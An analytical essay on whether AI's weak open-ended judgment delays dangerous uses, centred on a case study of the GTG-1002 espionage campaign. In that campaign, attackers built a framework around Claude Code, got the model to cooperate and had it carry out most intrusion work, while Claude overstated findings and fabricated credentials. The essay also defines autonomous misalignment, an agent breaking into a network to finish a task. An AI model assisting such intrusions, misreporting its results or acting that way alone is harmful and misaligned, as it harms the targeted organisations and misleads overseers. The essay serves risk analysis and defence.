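# How human attackers supply the judgment AI lacks, and which AI risks are still delayed

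## Checkable work, open-ended judgment and the claim that the gap buys time

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some kinds of work than at others. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now solve research-level mathematics problems and write entire programs. Developers increasingly run them as agents, which use tools to take a long series of actions toward a goal. These models are weaker at deciding which goals are worth pursuing and which plausible plans will fail. A plan to do great harm requires good decisions as well as technical skill, so a system that has only the skill may be less dangerous than people would expect from its test scores.

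Checkable work means tasks whose results someone can test quickly and reliably. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Checking whether a program runs or a password works is similarly easy. Open-ended judgment means making decisions that have no quick test of correctness, such as what to aim for, which target to choose, which idea to drop and when to stop. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it does people any good. Most projects involve both checkable work and open-ended judgment. A programmer can test in minutes whether an app works, but may wait a year to learn whether anybody wanted it.

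The judgment bottleneck is the limit on what AI can achieve that comes from its weaker open-ended judgment.

### Why training favors checkable work

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This cycle has to repeat a great many times.

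For checkable tasks, the scorer can be a small piece of software, so nobody has to read the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on the statistics of these methods, writes the score as v(x, y), where x is the task, y is the attempted answer and v is 0 or 1. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 using group relative policy optimization, a prominent method that uses such scores. In its basic form, the method samples a group of answers to one problem, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training pushes the model toward the right ones. If all the answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns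 nothing from that problem. The main remaining difficulty is therefore exploration, since right answers to hard problems may be rare.

Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* lists three requirements for this kind of practice. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Wei's conditions are similar, but he adds low noise, meaning that the score should closely track the real quality of the answer. He summarizes them as the "verifier's law", a rule of thumb that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that a benchmark without an easy check would be unlikely to become popular, so we can infer little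 from solved benchmarks about work that nobody could turn into a benchmark.

The same cycle works less well for a judgment task, such as a research director's choice of which one of five projects to fund. One attempt takes two years, the director cannot go back and try the other four, and the outcome depends partly on luck. Training would have a handful of noisy scores in place of millions of clean ones. Developers can ask people to rate the proposed choices instead, but then the model learns to produce what raters approve of. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this pressure concentrates a system's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They are writing about AI systems that do safety research, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

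Easy checking also helps after training. An agent with a good set of tests can write code, run the tests, see what failed and try again until its budget runs out, so it can usually recover from a bad early decision. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group ("SWE" stands for software engineering). He tried this on two very large software projects and judged that the AI completed something like three to twelve months of useful human work. When he set it to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimized, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. These are one person's estimates on a few tasks, and the research task was hard for reasons besides judgment. But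 the difference is large, and Greenblatt thinks that "taste" and "judgment" are improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to act as an agent. He suggests this may be partly because taste outside heavily trained fields comes mostly from pretraining, which he guesses improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

A commenter on the forum copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested another explanation: these projects go well partly because they are easy to break up and delegate. The commenter would expect less impressive results on work that could not be split among a giant team of people who each know little about the whole. If that is right, being easy to check is not enough by itself, and some technically checkable work will stay difficult because its parts depend on one another.

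### What "hard to verify" covers

People use "hard to verify" for several quite different problems, and how long the gap lasts depends on which of them is at issue.

Some tasks can be checked, but doing so is slow or expensive. Examples include the diet, a forecast and a business strategy. A developer can pay for the trial, or wait six months and score the old answers against what happened. AI may well take over this work sooner than other open-ended work, because companies can pay for the checks.

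Other tasks have no agreed standard, and waiting does not produce one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives ethical deliberation as an example. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that an open-ended request may have several valid answers that each satisfy only part of it, so a single pass-or-fail score discards most of the information a trainer would want. The goal itself can also be unclear. *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes tasks with unclear goals from tasks where the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether the work has met it, and argues that existing tests of AI contain too few of either kind.

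Training on human ratings also depends on whether people's judgment is good. Few people could write down a rule for spotting a bus in a photograph, but anyone can tell whether the answer is right, so human ratings are good training material for that task. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with research questions on which experts have shared the same error for decades. Their example is the "luminiferous aether" that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light; a model trained on those physicists' ratings would have learned their mistake.

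Sometimes the only real test of a method is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* raises this problem for research on controlling very advanced AI, where the decisive test would be to build the system and see what it does. Some attackers face a lesser version of the problem, because a rehearsal could expose them.

None of these boundaries is fixed. One current method replaces the single overall grade with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that another AI model applies one by one. The *Reward Modeling* survey reports consistent gains from this method in medical reasoning and scientific question answering. Progress may also be hard to see while it is happening. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested twelve models, released over three years, on one research-reproduction task. Measuring partial success revealed steady improvement in what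 had looked like a sudden new ability. The earliest attempts were so far off that a checker would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. This was a single task, and it involved reproducing research rather than choosing what to research, but it is a reason not to infer from models' unhelpful advice today that their judgment is not improving.

In September 2026 the gap was nonetheless wide. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that its new flagship model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Later that month, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that Astra had solved the last remaining problem. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, lists "poor strategic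 judgment" among the weaknesses that keep the model from replacing rare experts in weapons research.

The comparison is imperfect because it sets one company's model against another's. OpenAI's announcement praises Astra's judgment, but the test it cites measures whether the model stays within its authorized scope, not whether it picks a good plan. Anthropic's own models show the same split, however. The company reports that recent ones have passed the highest human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research, but that Mythos 5.1 still does not seem close to substituting for its research staff, especially the senior ones. Checkability also doesn't explain every difference between models. Mathematics and software benchmarks both rely heavily on automatic checks, but Astra leads only in mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee's comparison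 for the research organization Epoch AI, puts Astra at a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and at 164 on its software index, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Two claims about the gap

The claim that the gap delays dangerous uses of AI has a narrow version and a general one. Anthropic relies on the narrow version when it concludes that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The general version applies the same reasoning to every dangerous use. In its strongest form, the general version holds that causing a catastrophe takes many decisions that nobody can test in advance. Suppose a plan requires twenty such decisions, a bad call on any one ruins it, and an AI system gets each right 90% of the time. The plan then succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9^20), and better coding or chemistry would not raise that figure.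 The argument also holds that judgment improves more slowly than these technical skills. There should therefore be a period, possibly of years, in which AI can do nearly all the labor of an attack but still cannot carry one through, and governments and developers can use that period to build defenses.

The objection is that the AI does not have to do both jobs. A malicious person can supply the aim, choose the target, throw out bad ideas and decide when to stop, leaving the technical labor to the AI. Greenblatt describes this division of work in ordinary research, where people would still provide "ideas and some taste" while AI did what might be months of work alone. He is not discussing attackers, but his experience suggests how much labor a little guidance can direct. His written guidance for the big software projects took him one to two hours. If the projects represent even three months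 of full-time work, each hour of instruction produced upward of 250 hours of labor, not counting the reminders he gave along the way. He also expects large gains from having a person spend fifteen minutes every so often, perhaps once a day, giving the AI tips.

The person would not have to be brilliant, either. In the twenty-decision plan, someone who caught half of the AI's bad decisions would raise the chance of getting each decision right from 90% to 95%, and the whole plan's chance of success from 12% to about 36%.

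I made up those percentages to illustrate the argument. Real plans often allow second tries, which help the AI with or without a partner.

The objection assumes that the person has the judgment the AI lacks. Greenblatt, a professional researcher who knew what good software looks like, still found the AIs unimpressive at taking advice. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. An attacker who also has poor judgment may gain very little from directing such a system. How much the gap delays a given kind of attack therefore depends on who is likely to attempt it.

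### Misuse and autonomous misalignment

It also depends on whether a malicious person is involved. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes using AI. The operator is the person who directs the AI system during an attack. Autonomous misalignment is harm from an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend, with no malicious person directing it. An extortionist who tells an agent to break into a hospital's network is misusing AI, however much of the work the agent does alone. It would be autonomous misalignment if an agent given a harmless task broke into the same network because doing so helped it finish.

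Buck Shlegeris's *Two different meanings of “misuse”* distinguishes misuse by weak actors, who gain a destructive ability they never had, such as designing a biological weapon, from misuse by already powerful actors, who use AI to tighten their control. Developers can train models to refuse the weak actor's requests, but this works less well against the powerful actor, who is often the system's legitimate owner. The two also start with different amounts of judgment. A head of government may have decades of practice in strategy and a staff of advisers, while a lone attacker may have neither.

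Companies sometimes draw the line between misuse and misalignment in different places. Anthropic's threat model for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that can pursue goals while concealing what they do. It includes cases where someone deliberately directs such a system toward harm. The judgment bottleneck depends on whether such a person is involved, because an operator can correct a bad plan that an AI system acting alone would have to catch itself.

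Whether the bottleneck delays a particular threat comes down to five questions:

1. Which parts of the threat are checkable work, and which need open-ended judgment?
2. How much could a person and an AI system achieve together, compared with what the person could do by other means?
3. Do the people likely to attempt it have the judgment that the AI lacks?
4. What do tests and real cases show, in biological weapons, in cyber attacks and in attempts to seize power?
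5. Could an AI system do the same thing with no malicious person directing it?

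## Dividing an attack into technical labor and judgment

Dividing an attack into steps and asking whether each step's result can be checked shows which parts need judgment. The steps have to be small, because a single instruction often contains two tasks. For example, "use the stolen password" involves deciding whether to log in at all and testing whether the password opens the account. The test has a checkable result, so an AI system can do it repeatedly without supervision. The decision requires judgment because the login might alert the victim, and the attacker may not learn of that for weeks. Someone has to weigh that risk against the value of the account.

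Taking out the checkable parts usually leaves six judgments:

1. What the attack is for. An intrusion can succeed technically and still bring its sponsor nothing of use, and no test during the operation will reveal that.
2. Which target to attack. An attacker who picks one company rarely learns what another would have yielded.
3. Whether to proceed. Going further may bring more access, but it also gives the victim more chances to notice.
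4. Which finding matters. An intruder may copy a million records when the sponsor wants twelve of them.
5. Whether the AI's report is true. Parts of a report may be easy to test, but somebody has to doubt them first.
6. What to do with the proceeds. A thief can sell stolen data, use it for extortion or quietly keep it, and each choice spoils some of the others.

How hard these judgments are depends on the attacker. The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2025) points out in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* that a ransomware gang can tolerate an AI that botches some jobs, because there are plenty of other victims. An intelligence service that wants the secrets of one particular head of state has no alternative target, so a bad decision to proceed could make the whole operation fail.

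### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, and it published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs. It built a software framework around the product that split each operation into small tasks, assigned them to many copies of Claude and tracked the results.

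Anthropic divides the operation into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the campaign and choosing targets | Very little | Chose the targets, built the framework and got Claude to cooperate |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and picked out the valuable ones | Gave the direction to start and reviewed the findings |
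| 3. Finding weaknesses | Found and tested weaknesses, wrote them up and, once it had approval, broke in | Reviewed the write-up and approved the break-in |
| 4. Collecting credentials and moving through the network | Gathered passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorized their use, especially on sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take and what to keep |
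| 6. Documentation and handoff | Wrote records of the whole operation | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

People still set the objective, chose the targets, and decided when to go ahead and how to use the proceeds. Uren calls their remaining work "management-level decisions", such as accepting a risk or deciding which intelligence to collect first. They also had to judge whether Claude's reports were true.

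Claude and the human operators shared the remaining judgment about which findings mattered. Claude picked out the most valuable databases and ranked the stolen material, and the operators then reviewed its recommendations. Deciding what a foreign intelligence service would find valuable takes open-ended judgment, and Claude made the first attempt at it. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to assess how good Claude's choices were.

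A shorter summary that Anthropic published under the same title puts human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign but doesn't list them. The full report names three approvals: moving from reconnaissance to attack, using the stolen credentials, and settling what data to take and keep. Adding the choice of target and the handoff would make five. Each campaign began when an operator entered a target, so if all 30 had run to the end, people would have made about 120 to 180 decisions in total. The real number was probably lower, since most of the attempts failed. Some later attacks involved fewer human decisions or none. One example is the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, which *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defense, contrasts with this attack.

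When a person makes a decision during an attack, that doesn't show that the AI couldn't have made it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified about the campaign in December 2025, at a hearing that the House Committee on Homeland Security published as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at various points, and that the models requested approval before going on. The attackers may have required approval because they doubted Claude's judgment, or because they wanted to control a politically risky operation even if they trusted it. Only the first reason would be evidence of a judgment bottleneck.

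### Minutes of review against hours of work

Anthropic gives times for two example sequences. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness in a target's systems and exploiting it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

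The human share is the operator's time divided by the combined time of the operator and Claude. For exploitation, it ranges from 0.8%, when the shortest review (2 minutes) is paired with the longest AI run (240 minutes), to 14%, when the longest review (10 minutes) is paired with the shortest run (60 minutes). For data extraction, the same calculation gives a range from 1.4% (5 of 365 minutes) to 14% (20 of 140 minutes). The midpoints of the time ranges give about 4% for exploitation and 5% for extraction.

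The human share of the work in these attacks, a twentieth, doesn't measure how much people contributed to their success. A decision's importance depends on what would have happened if it had gone the other way, which has little to do with how long it took. Entering a target's name takes seconds, but if the target holds nothing the sponsor wants, the hours of competent AI work that follow are wasted.

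The time operators spend on reviews also doesn't show how much judgment they contribute. Two operators could each spend five minutes reviewing every proposal from Claude. If one approves them all, a one-line script could do the same job. If the other correctly rejects half, the operation may depend on those rejections to make any progress. Anthropic hasn't published how often GTG-1002's operators overruled Claude or how those cases turned out, so we can't tell which of the two they resembled.

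The timings also leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this work "human intensive" and the hardest part of the system. It took a lot of judgment as well as programming, because somebody had to decide how to divide an operation, in what order to run the parts, and where Claude should stop and wait for a person. The framework then applied those decisions to every target.

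How much this changes the human share depends on how often the attackers reuse the framework. Suppose, for illustration, that it took 300 hours to build. Spread over 30 targets, that is ten hours of human work per target, more than Claude's longest run in either example. Spread over 3,000 targets, it is six minutes each. Counting only review time may therefore greatly understate the human work in the first campaign to use such a system, but only slightly understate it by the hundredth.

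### What the 80 to 90 percent refers to

The best-known figure from the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90% of it, but Anthropic has described that percentage in several ways. Anthropic applies the figure to "tactical work" in the full report, where it puts the human part at 10 to 20% of total effort, and to "the campaign" in the summary. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks, and in his spoken testimony he applied it to the work that people previously had to do.

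These four wordings describe different quantities. A percentage of tactical work leaves out some of the most important human decisions, such as choosing an objective, because they aren't tactical. A count of tasks may give approving a break-in no more weight than running a routine scan. The most defensible wording is the full report's, which says that Claude did most of the hands-on work between human decisions.

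Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude, under one human operator, did the work of a ten-person team. This roughly fits the arithmetic. If people supply a tenth of the effort, they can do about ten times as much work as they could alone, and if they supply a fifth, about five times as much. The estimate is about the volume of work. A team of ten experienced hackers might have attempted the same amount and broken into more of the 30 targets, or fewer.

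### Why someone had to check Claude's claims

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic concluded that the attackers had to validate all its claimed results carefully, and that this remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

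Claude could report false credentials even though passwords are easy to check, because a check only helps if someone or something carries it out and reports the result faithfully. In training, a separate scorer does that, but in this operation Claude both did the work and reported on it. When Claude reported that it had access to an account, the operator had only that report to rely on until something other than Claude confirmed it.

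Attackers could automate much of this checking. A small program could test every password before it went into the report, without human judgment. Inflated discoveries are harder to catch. To see that a supposedly secret document is worthless, a reviewer has to know what is already public and what the sponsor already has, and no simple program can look that up. A reviewer also sees only what Claude reported, so checking can't recover a valuable finding that Claude left out.

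Unchecked errors also compound, as in the twenty-decision plan. At the same hearing before the House Committee on Homeland Security, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates cited a Stanford test in which an AI agent looked for weaknesses in a live network. The agent outperformed nine out of ten professional participants, but only 82% of the weaknesses it reported were valid. That was a different system on a different task, but at that rate, if an operation relied on three findings in a row, all three would be valid only about 55% of the time (0.82^3, assuming the errors are independent).

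Graham testified that this checking took operators' time and limited the campaign's effectiveness. That is hard to reconcile with reviews of two to ten minutes. Perhaps most claims were quick to test, the published times omit some of the checking, or the operators were not careful enough. The last possibility would help explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded, but so would well-defended targets.

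### Doubts about the campaign's autonomy

Many security researchers did not believe Anthropic's account or thought it exaggerated what had happened. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some called it "made up". SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* repeated a remark by the independent researcher Michal Wozniak, who dismissed the operation as "fancy automation, nothing else".

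In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why models would give these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery and refusals. Part of the answer is that the attackers didn't succeed that often. The 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much it did well, and Anthropic's own account describes many false claims by Claude and many failed intrusions. But Tentler's question is still a good objection to the stronger interpretation, that Claude carried out long operations competently with almost no help.

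Ars Technica also asked why attackers would remove people from the process if so few attacks succeed, and whether more traditional methods would have done better. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches, and the answer also depends on what the attackers wanted. Uren thinks the campaign looks less like a regular intelligence operation than a research project on how to use AI in espionage. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with access to private models would be unlikely to pick a closely watched American one unless it wanted attention. Both are guesses about motive, but if either is right, a failed break-in mattered much less to these attackers than it would have to ordinary spies, and the low success rate is weak evidence that they chose the wrong method.

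Another complaint, from the researcher Kevin Beaumont, was that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders can already detect them. Uren replies that the innovation was in the framework, not in any particular hacking tool, and that open-source tools are what one would expect in such an experiment. He seems right, at least about the division of labor, because an attacker who hands familiar work to a machine still saves the labor. Unimpressive results in 2025 are also little reassurance about later systems. The computer scientist Toby Murray, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, warns that even people who find current AI hacking "lame" would be foolish to assume it will stay that way.

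Critics who want evidence they can inspect are harder to answer. Beaumont complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would help other defenders recognize the same attackers. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but listed what remained unknown, including how often people had to intervene, where the model made things up and which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well. The research organization MITRE has since added the operation to its public catalog of attacks, as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but nearly every line of the entry cites the same source, so it is not independent confirmation.

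Anthropic's main evidence of autonomy is the pace of the operation. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's summary originally said thousands per second, which the company corrected the next day. A person couldn't enter requests that fast, so the pace is good evidence that people weren't directing each action. But an ordinary script can also act several times a second without deciding anything, so the pace can't show how much of the judgment was Claude's.

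The two sides disagree less about the basic division of work than the headlines suggested. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and that Claude listed a target's systems but did not test them until a person had reviewed the list. The published account is reasonable evidence that people chose the targets and approved the main steps while Claude did most of the work in between, though it all comes from one company.

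It is much weaker evidence about how much human effort the campaign took. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. If officials spent weeks deciding which 30 organizations to attack, or analysts spent months reading what the attackers stole, little of that work would appear in the company's records. The human share of the whole operation could therefore be well above 20%, and the unrecorded work would be largely judgment.

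## Estimating what a person and an AI can do together

A simple model treats an operation as having two thresholds, one for labor and one for judgment. The attacker has to reach both, and extra labor can't make up for missing judgment. In a case of misuse, the available labor is the person's plus the AI's, and the available judgment is the better of the two. If the operation needs labor L and judgment J, a person and an AI succeed together when

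labor(person) + labor(AI) ≥ L, and max(judgment(person), judgment(AI)) ≥ J.

An AI system acting alone has to reach both thresholds by itself.

Suppose that an intrusion needs 60 units of labor and 70 of judgment. An AI has 90 units of labor and 40 of judgment, and a retired intelligence officer who cannot program has 5 and 80. Neither could carry out the intrusion alone, but together they can, because their labor adds up to 95 and they can rely on the officer's judgment of 80. A teenager with 5 units of labor and 30 of judgment would fail with the same AI, even if it could do ten times the labor, because the higher of their two judgment scores is only 40. The teenager succeeds only once the AI's own judgment reaches 70, when the AI could also succeed with nobody directing it. In this model, the judgment bottleneck never holds back the officer, but it holds back incompetent attackers for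 exactly as long as it holds back AI acting alone.

The model leaves out the limits of human attention. The officer's 80 units of judgment count only in the decisions that the officer considers.

It also assumes that somebody can tell whose judgment is better. A person who can't tell when the AI is wrong may follow its bad advice and overrule its good advice, and the pair could then do worse than the AI alone. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) cites a study by Otis and colleagues that gives some support for this. In that study, AI business advice for small and medium-sized firms in Kenya did not help the lowest-performing ones. Running a business is very different from running an attack, but both involve acting on advice that is hard to check.

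Assuming that a person and an AI together do only as well as the better of the two can also be too pessimistic. Two imperfect judges who make different mistakes can do better together than either would alone. In the twenty-decision plan, for example, the person tripled the chance of success by catching half of the AI's errors.

### How much faster the work goes

Someone with good judgment still takes time to use it. Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit, Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

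S = 1/(h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the original work that people still do, and k is how many times faster the AI does the rest. For example, a job might take people 1,000 hours without AI, with k equal to 50. If h is 0.15, people still work 150 hours, and the AI does the other 850 hours of work in 17 hours. The job takes 167 hours, so it goes about 6 times faster. If h is 0.02, people work 20 hours and the AI works 19.6, so the job goes about 25 times faster.

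Even an infinitely fast AI would raise the first figure only from 6 to 6.7, because the 150 hours of human work would remain. An attacker in that position gains far more by letting the AI make some of the decisions than by getting a faster model.

The human share of the hours in an AI-assisted campaign is too high to use as h, because the AI has already shortened the rest of the work. In the first example, people do 15% of the original work, but that takes 150 of the 167 hours in the AI-assisted job, or 90%.

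The same mistake can also make the speed-up look too small. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators' review time was about 5% of the combined time. If Claude worked 50 times faster than people, every 5 hours of review and 95 hours of AI work replaced 4,755 hours of human work. The true h would then be about 0.1% and the speed-up about 48, but putting 5% into the formula gives a speed-up of only 14. If Claude worked no faster than people, the same 5% would mean no speed-up. We therefore can't infer much about speed from the measured share unless we also know how long people would have taken to do the AI's part.

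Amdahl's law also assumes that using the AI creates no new work, but checking its claims takes time. If checking added 50 hours to the example in which people keep 2% of the work, the job would take about 90 hours and the speed-up would fall from 25 to 11.

### How many operations one person can supervise

The speed-up describes a single operation, but an operator doesn't have to sit and wait while the AI works. Robotics researchers study a similar problem, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that term for the number of robots one person can operate at once. In the common version of the equation,

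fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) defines neglect time as how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a set level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore that performance. For an AI agent, neglect time is how long the agent can work before it needs a decision from a person.

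At the midpoints of Anthropic's time ranges for breaking into a system, Claude worked for 150 minutes and the operator reviewed for 6. The fan-out is 150/6 + 1, or 26, which is the inverse of the measured human share (6 of 156 minutes). We can therefore use that share to calculate a limit on how many operations a person could run at once, but not how much faster an operation goes.

The real limit is probably lower. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, argues that the older equations are too optimistic because neglect time mixes up what a robot can do with how its operator behaves. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) also revises the equation to account for the human element. An operator with 26 agents is busy every minute, so whenever two agents finish together, one has to wait.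 The operator also has to remember what each operation was about. If that takes four minutes each time, the fan-out drops to 16, and if a proper review takes half an hour, it drops to 6.

Attackers therefore have to choose between running more operations and giving each one more care. In an eight-hour day, an operator can do 80 six-minute reviews or 16 half-hour ones. If the quick reviews lead to a break-in 5% of the time and the careful ones 25% of the time, both methods produce four break-ins a day. But the quick method also produces 76 failures, compared with 12 for the careful one. The extra failures matter less to a ransomware gang than to a spy with only one target.

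### How many people become capable

These calculations describe one operator, but the total danger also depends on how many people could be that operator. Imagine 1,000 people who want to carry out the same attack. Five have both the technical skill and the judgment, 100 have only the judgment, 20 have only the skill, and 875 have neither.

Without AI, five of them can do it. An AI that supplies the labor makes the 100 who have only judgment capable too, for a total of 105. It doesn't help the 20 who have only skill, because they could already do that labor themselves. An AI that also supplies judgment makes all 1,000 capable.

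Now suppose only 5 people have judgment without skill, and 970 have neither.

| People able to carry out the attack | 100 have only judgment | 5 have only judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 5 |
| AI supplies the labor | 105 | 10 |
| AI supplies labor and judgment | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both columns assume the same AI and the same number of people who want to do harm, but AI labor multiplies the number of capable attackers by 21 in the first column and only doubles it in the second. The difference comes from how many people have judgment but no skill. Relying on the judgment bottleneck would have been a bad mistake in the first column, while in the second the bottleneck would still hold back 990 out of 1,000 people.

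The size of that group depends partly on how people acquire judgment. If people can learn which plans fail only by spending years doing the technical work, almost everyone with the judgment will also have the skill, and AI labor will add few new attackers. If they can learn it elsewhere, for instance by managing projects or running other kinds of crime, the group could be large.

Attacks can still increase a lot when there are few new attackers. If each capable person used to run one operation at a time and can now supervise six, the five original experts alone go from 5 operations to 30. The newly capable people bring the total to 60 in the second column and 630 in the first.

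The example holds fixed several things that vary in reality. Skill and judgment come in degrees, and some people would form the intent only after learning the attack had become feasible. The skill and judgment required also differ between attacks, so someone with enough judgment for a crude fraud may have far too little for a biological weapon.

### Two kinds of judgment

Agrawal and colleagues replace the thresholds with continuous quantities in a July 2025 working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The paper is about ordinary workers, but the same structure applies quite well to attackers.

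They divide judgment into two kinds. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice something worth starting or improving. Payoff judgment is knowing what to do in a given situation, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a diagnosis. An attacker would use opportunity judgment to see that a neglected supplier offers a way into a company, and payoff judgment to decide whether to sell the stolen files or use them for extortion.

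A worker in the model finds an opportunity with probability γ, puts effort into it, and then looks for another. The process stops the first time the search fails. If each opportunity is worth M on average after costs, and there is no discounting of the future, the whole process is worth

V = γM/(1 − γ).

V equals M when γ is 0.5 and is nine times M when γ is 0.9. A tool that makes each opportunity worth $1,000 more is therefore worth $1,000 to a worker with the lower γ and $9,000 to a worker with the higher one. This is why opportunity judgment always makes a tool more valuable in the model.

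Technical skill has the opposite effect. In the version of the model that Agrawal and colleagues solve in full, a tool of quality θ adds θ/s to the value of each opportunity for a worker of skill s, so someone with half the skill gets twice the benefit. Together, these results mean that the person who gains most from AI has little technical skill but is good at spotting opportunities, like the malicious partner in the objection to the judgment bottleneck.

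The result for payoff judgment is less clear. A tool makes success easier, but people respond by putting in less effort, so the chance of success may not rise. In the fully solved version, the two effects cancel exactly, and better payoff judgment adds nothing to the tool's value. An attacker who lets the AI do the work and stops watching closely could likewise be no more likely to succeed.

The model does not separately represent a person's ability to doubt an AI's report. In the medical example, a doctor with good payoff judgment acts on a wrong diagnosis as readily as on a right one. This is a serious gap when applying the model to attackers, since false reports were among the main problems for GTG-1002.

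Agrawal and colleagues also compare a person using a tool with full automation. They assume that an automated system relies on judgment fixed in advance, which is always somewhat worse than a person's judgment would be at the time. Small losses become large ones because the process repeats. If automation lowers γ by a fifth, from 0.9 to 0.72, the multiplier falls from 9 to about 2.6. They conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because they also raise the value of the human judgment that automation gives up.

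I would not rely on this conclusion when thinking about AI acting alone. It depends on the gap in judgment staying constant while the tools improve, and that gap may close. Fixed judgment is a fair description of a set of rules, or of GTG-1002's framework, but less so of an agent that can change its plan halfway through. The comparison also concerns which arrangement is more profitable, but an AI system pursuing its own aims only has to be good enough to succeed, even if a person with a tool would do better.

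### A quantitative model of cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to put numbers on real kinds of attack. The project comes from SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management. It covers nine scenarios, from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a top state agency conducting espionage, and calculates the expected yearly damage from each as

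number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In one scenario, ten-person gangs use ransomware against small businesses. In the model's pre-AI baseline, 10 such gangs each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, for a total of roughly $102 million a year.

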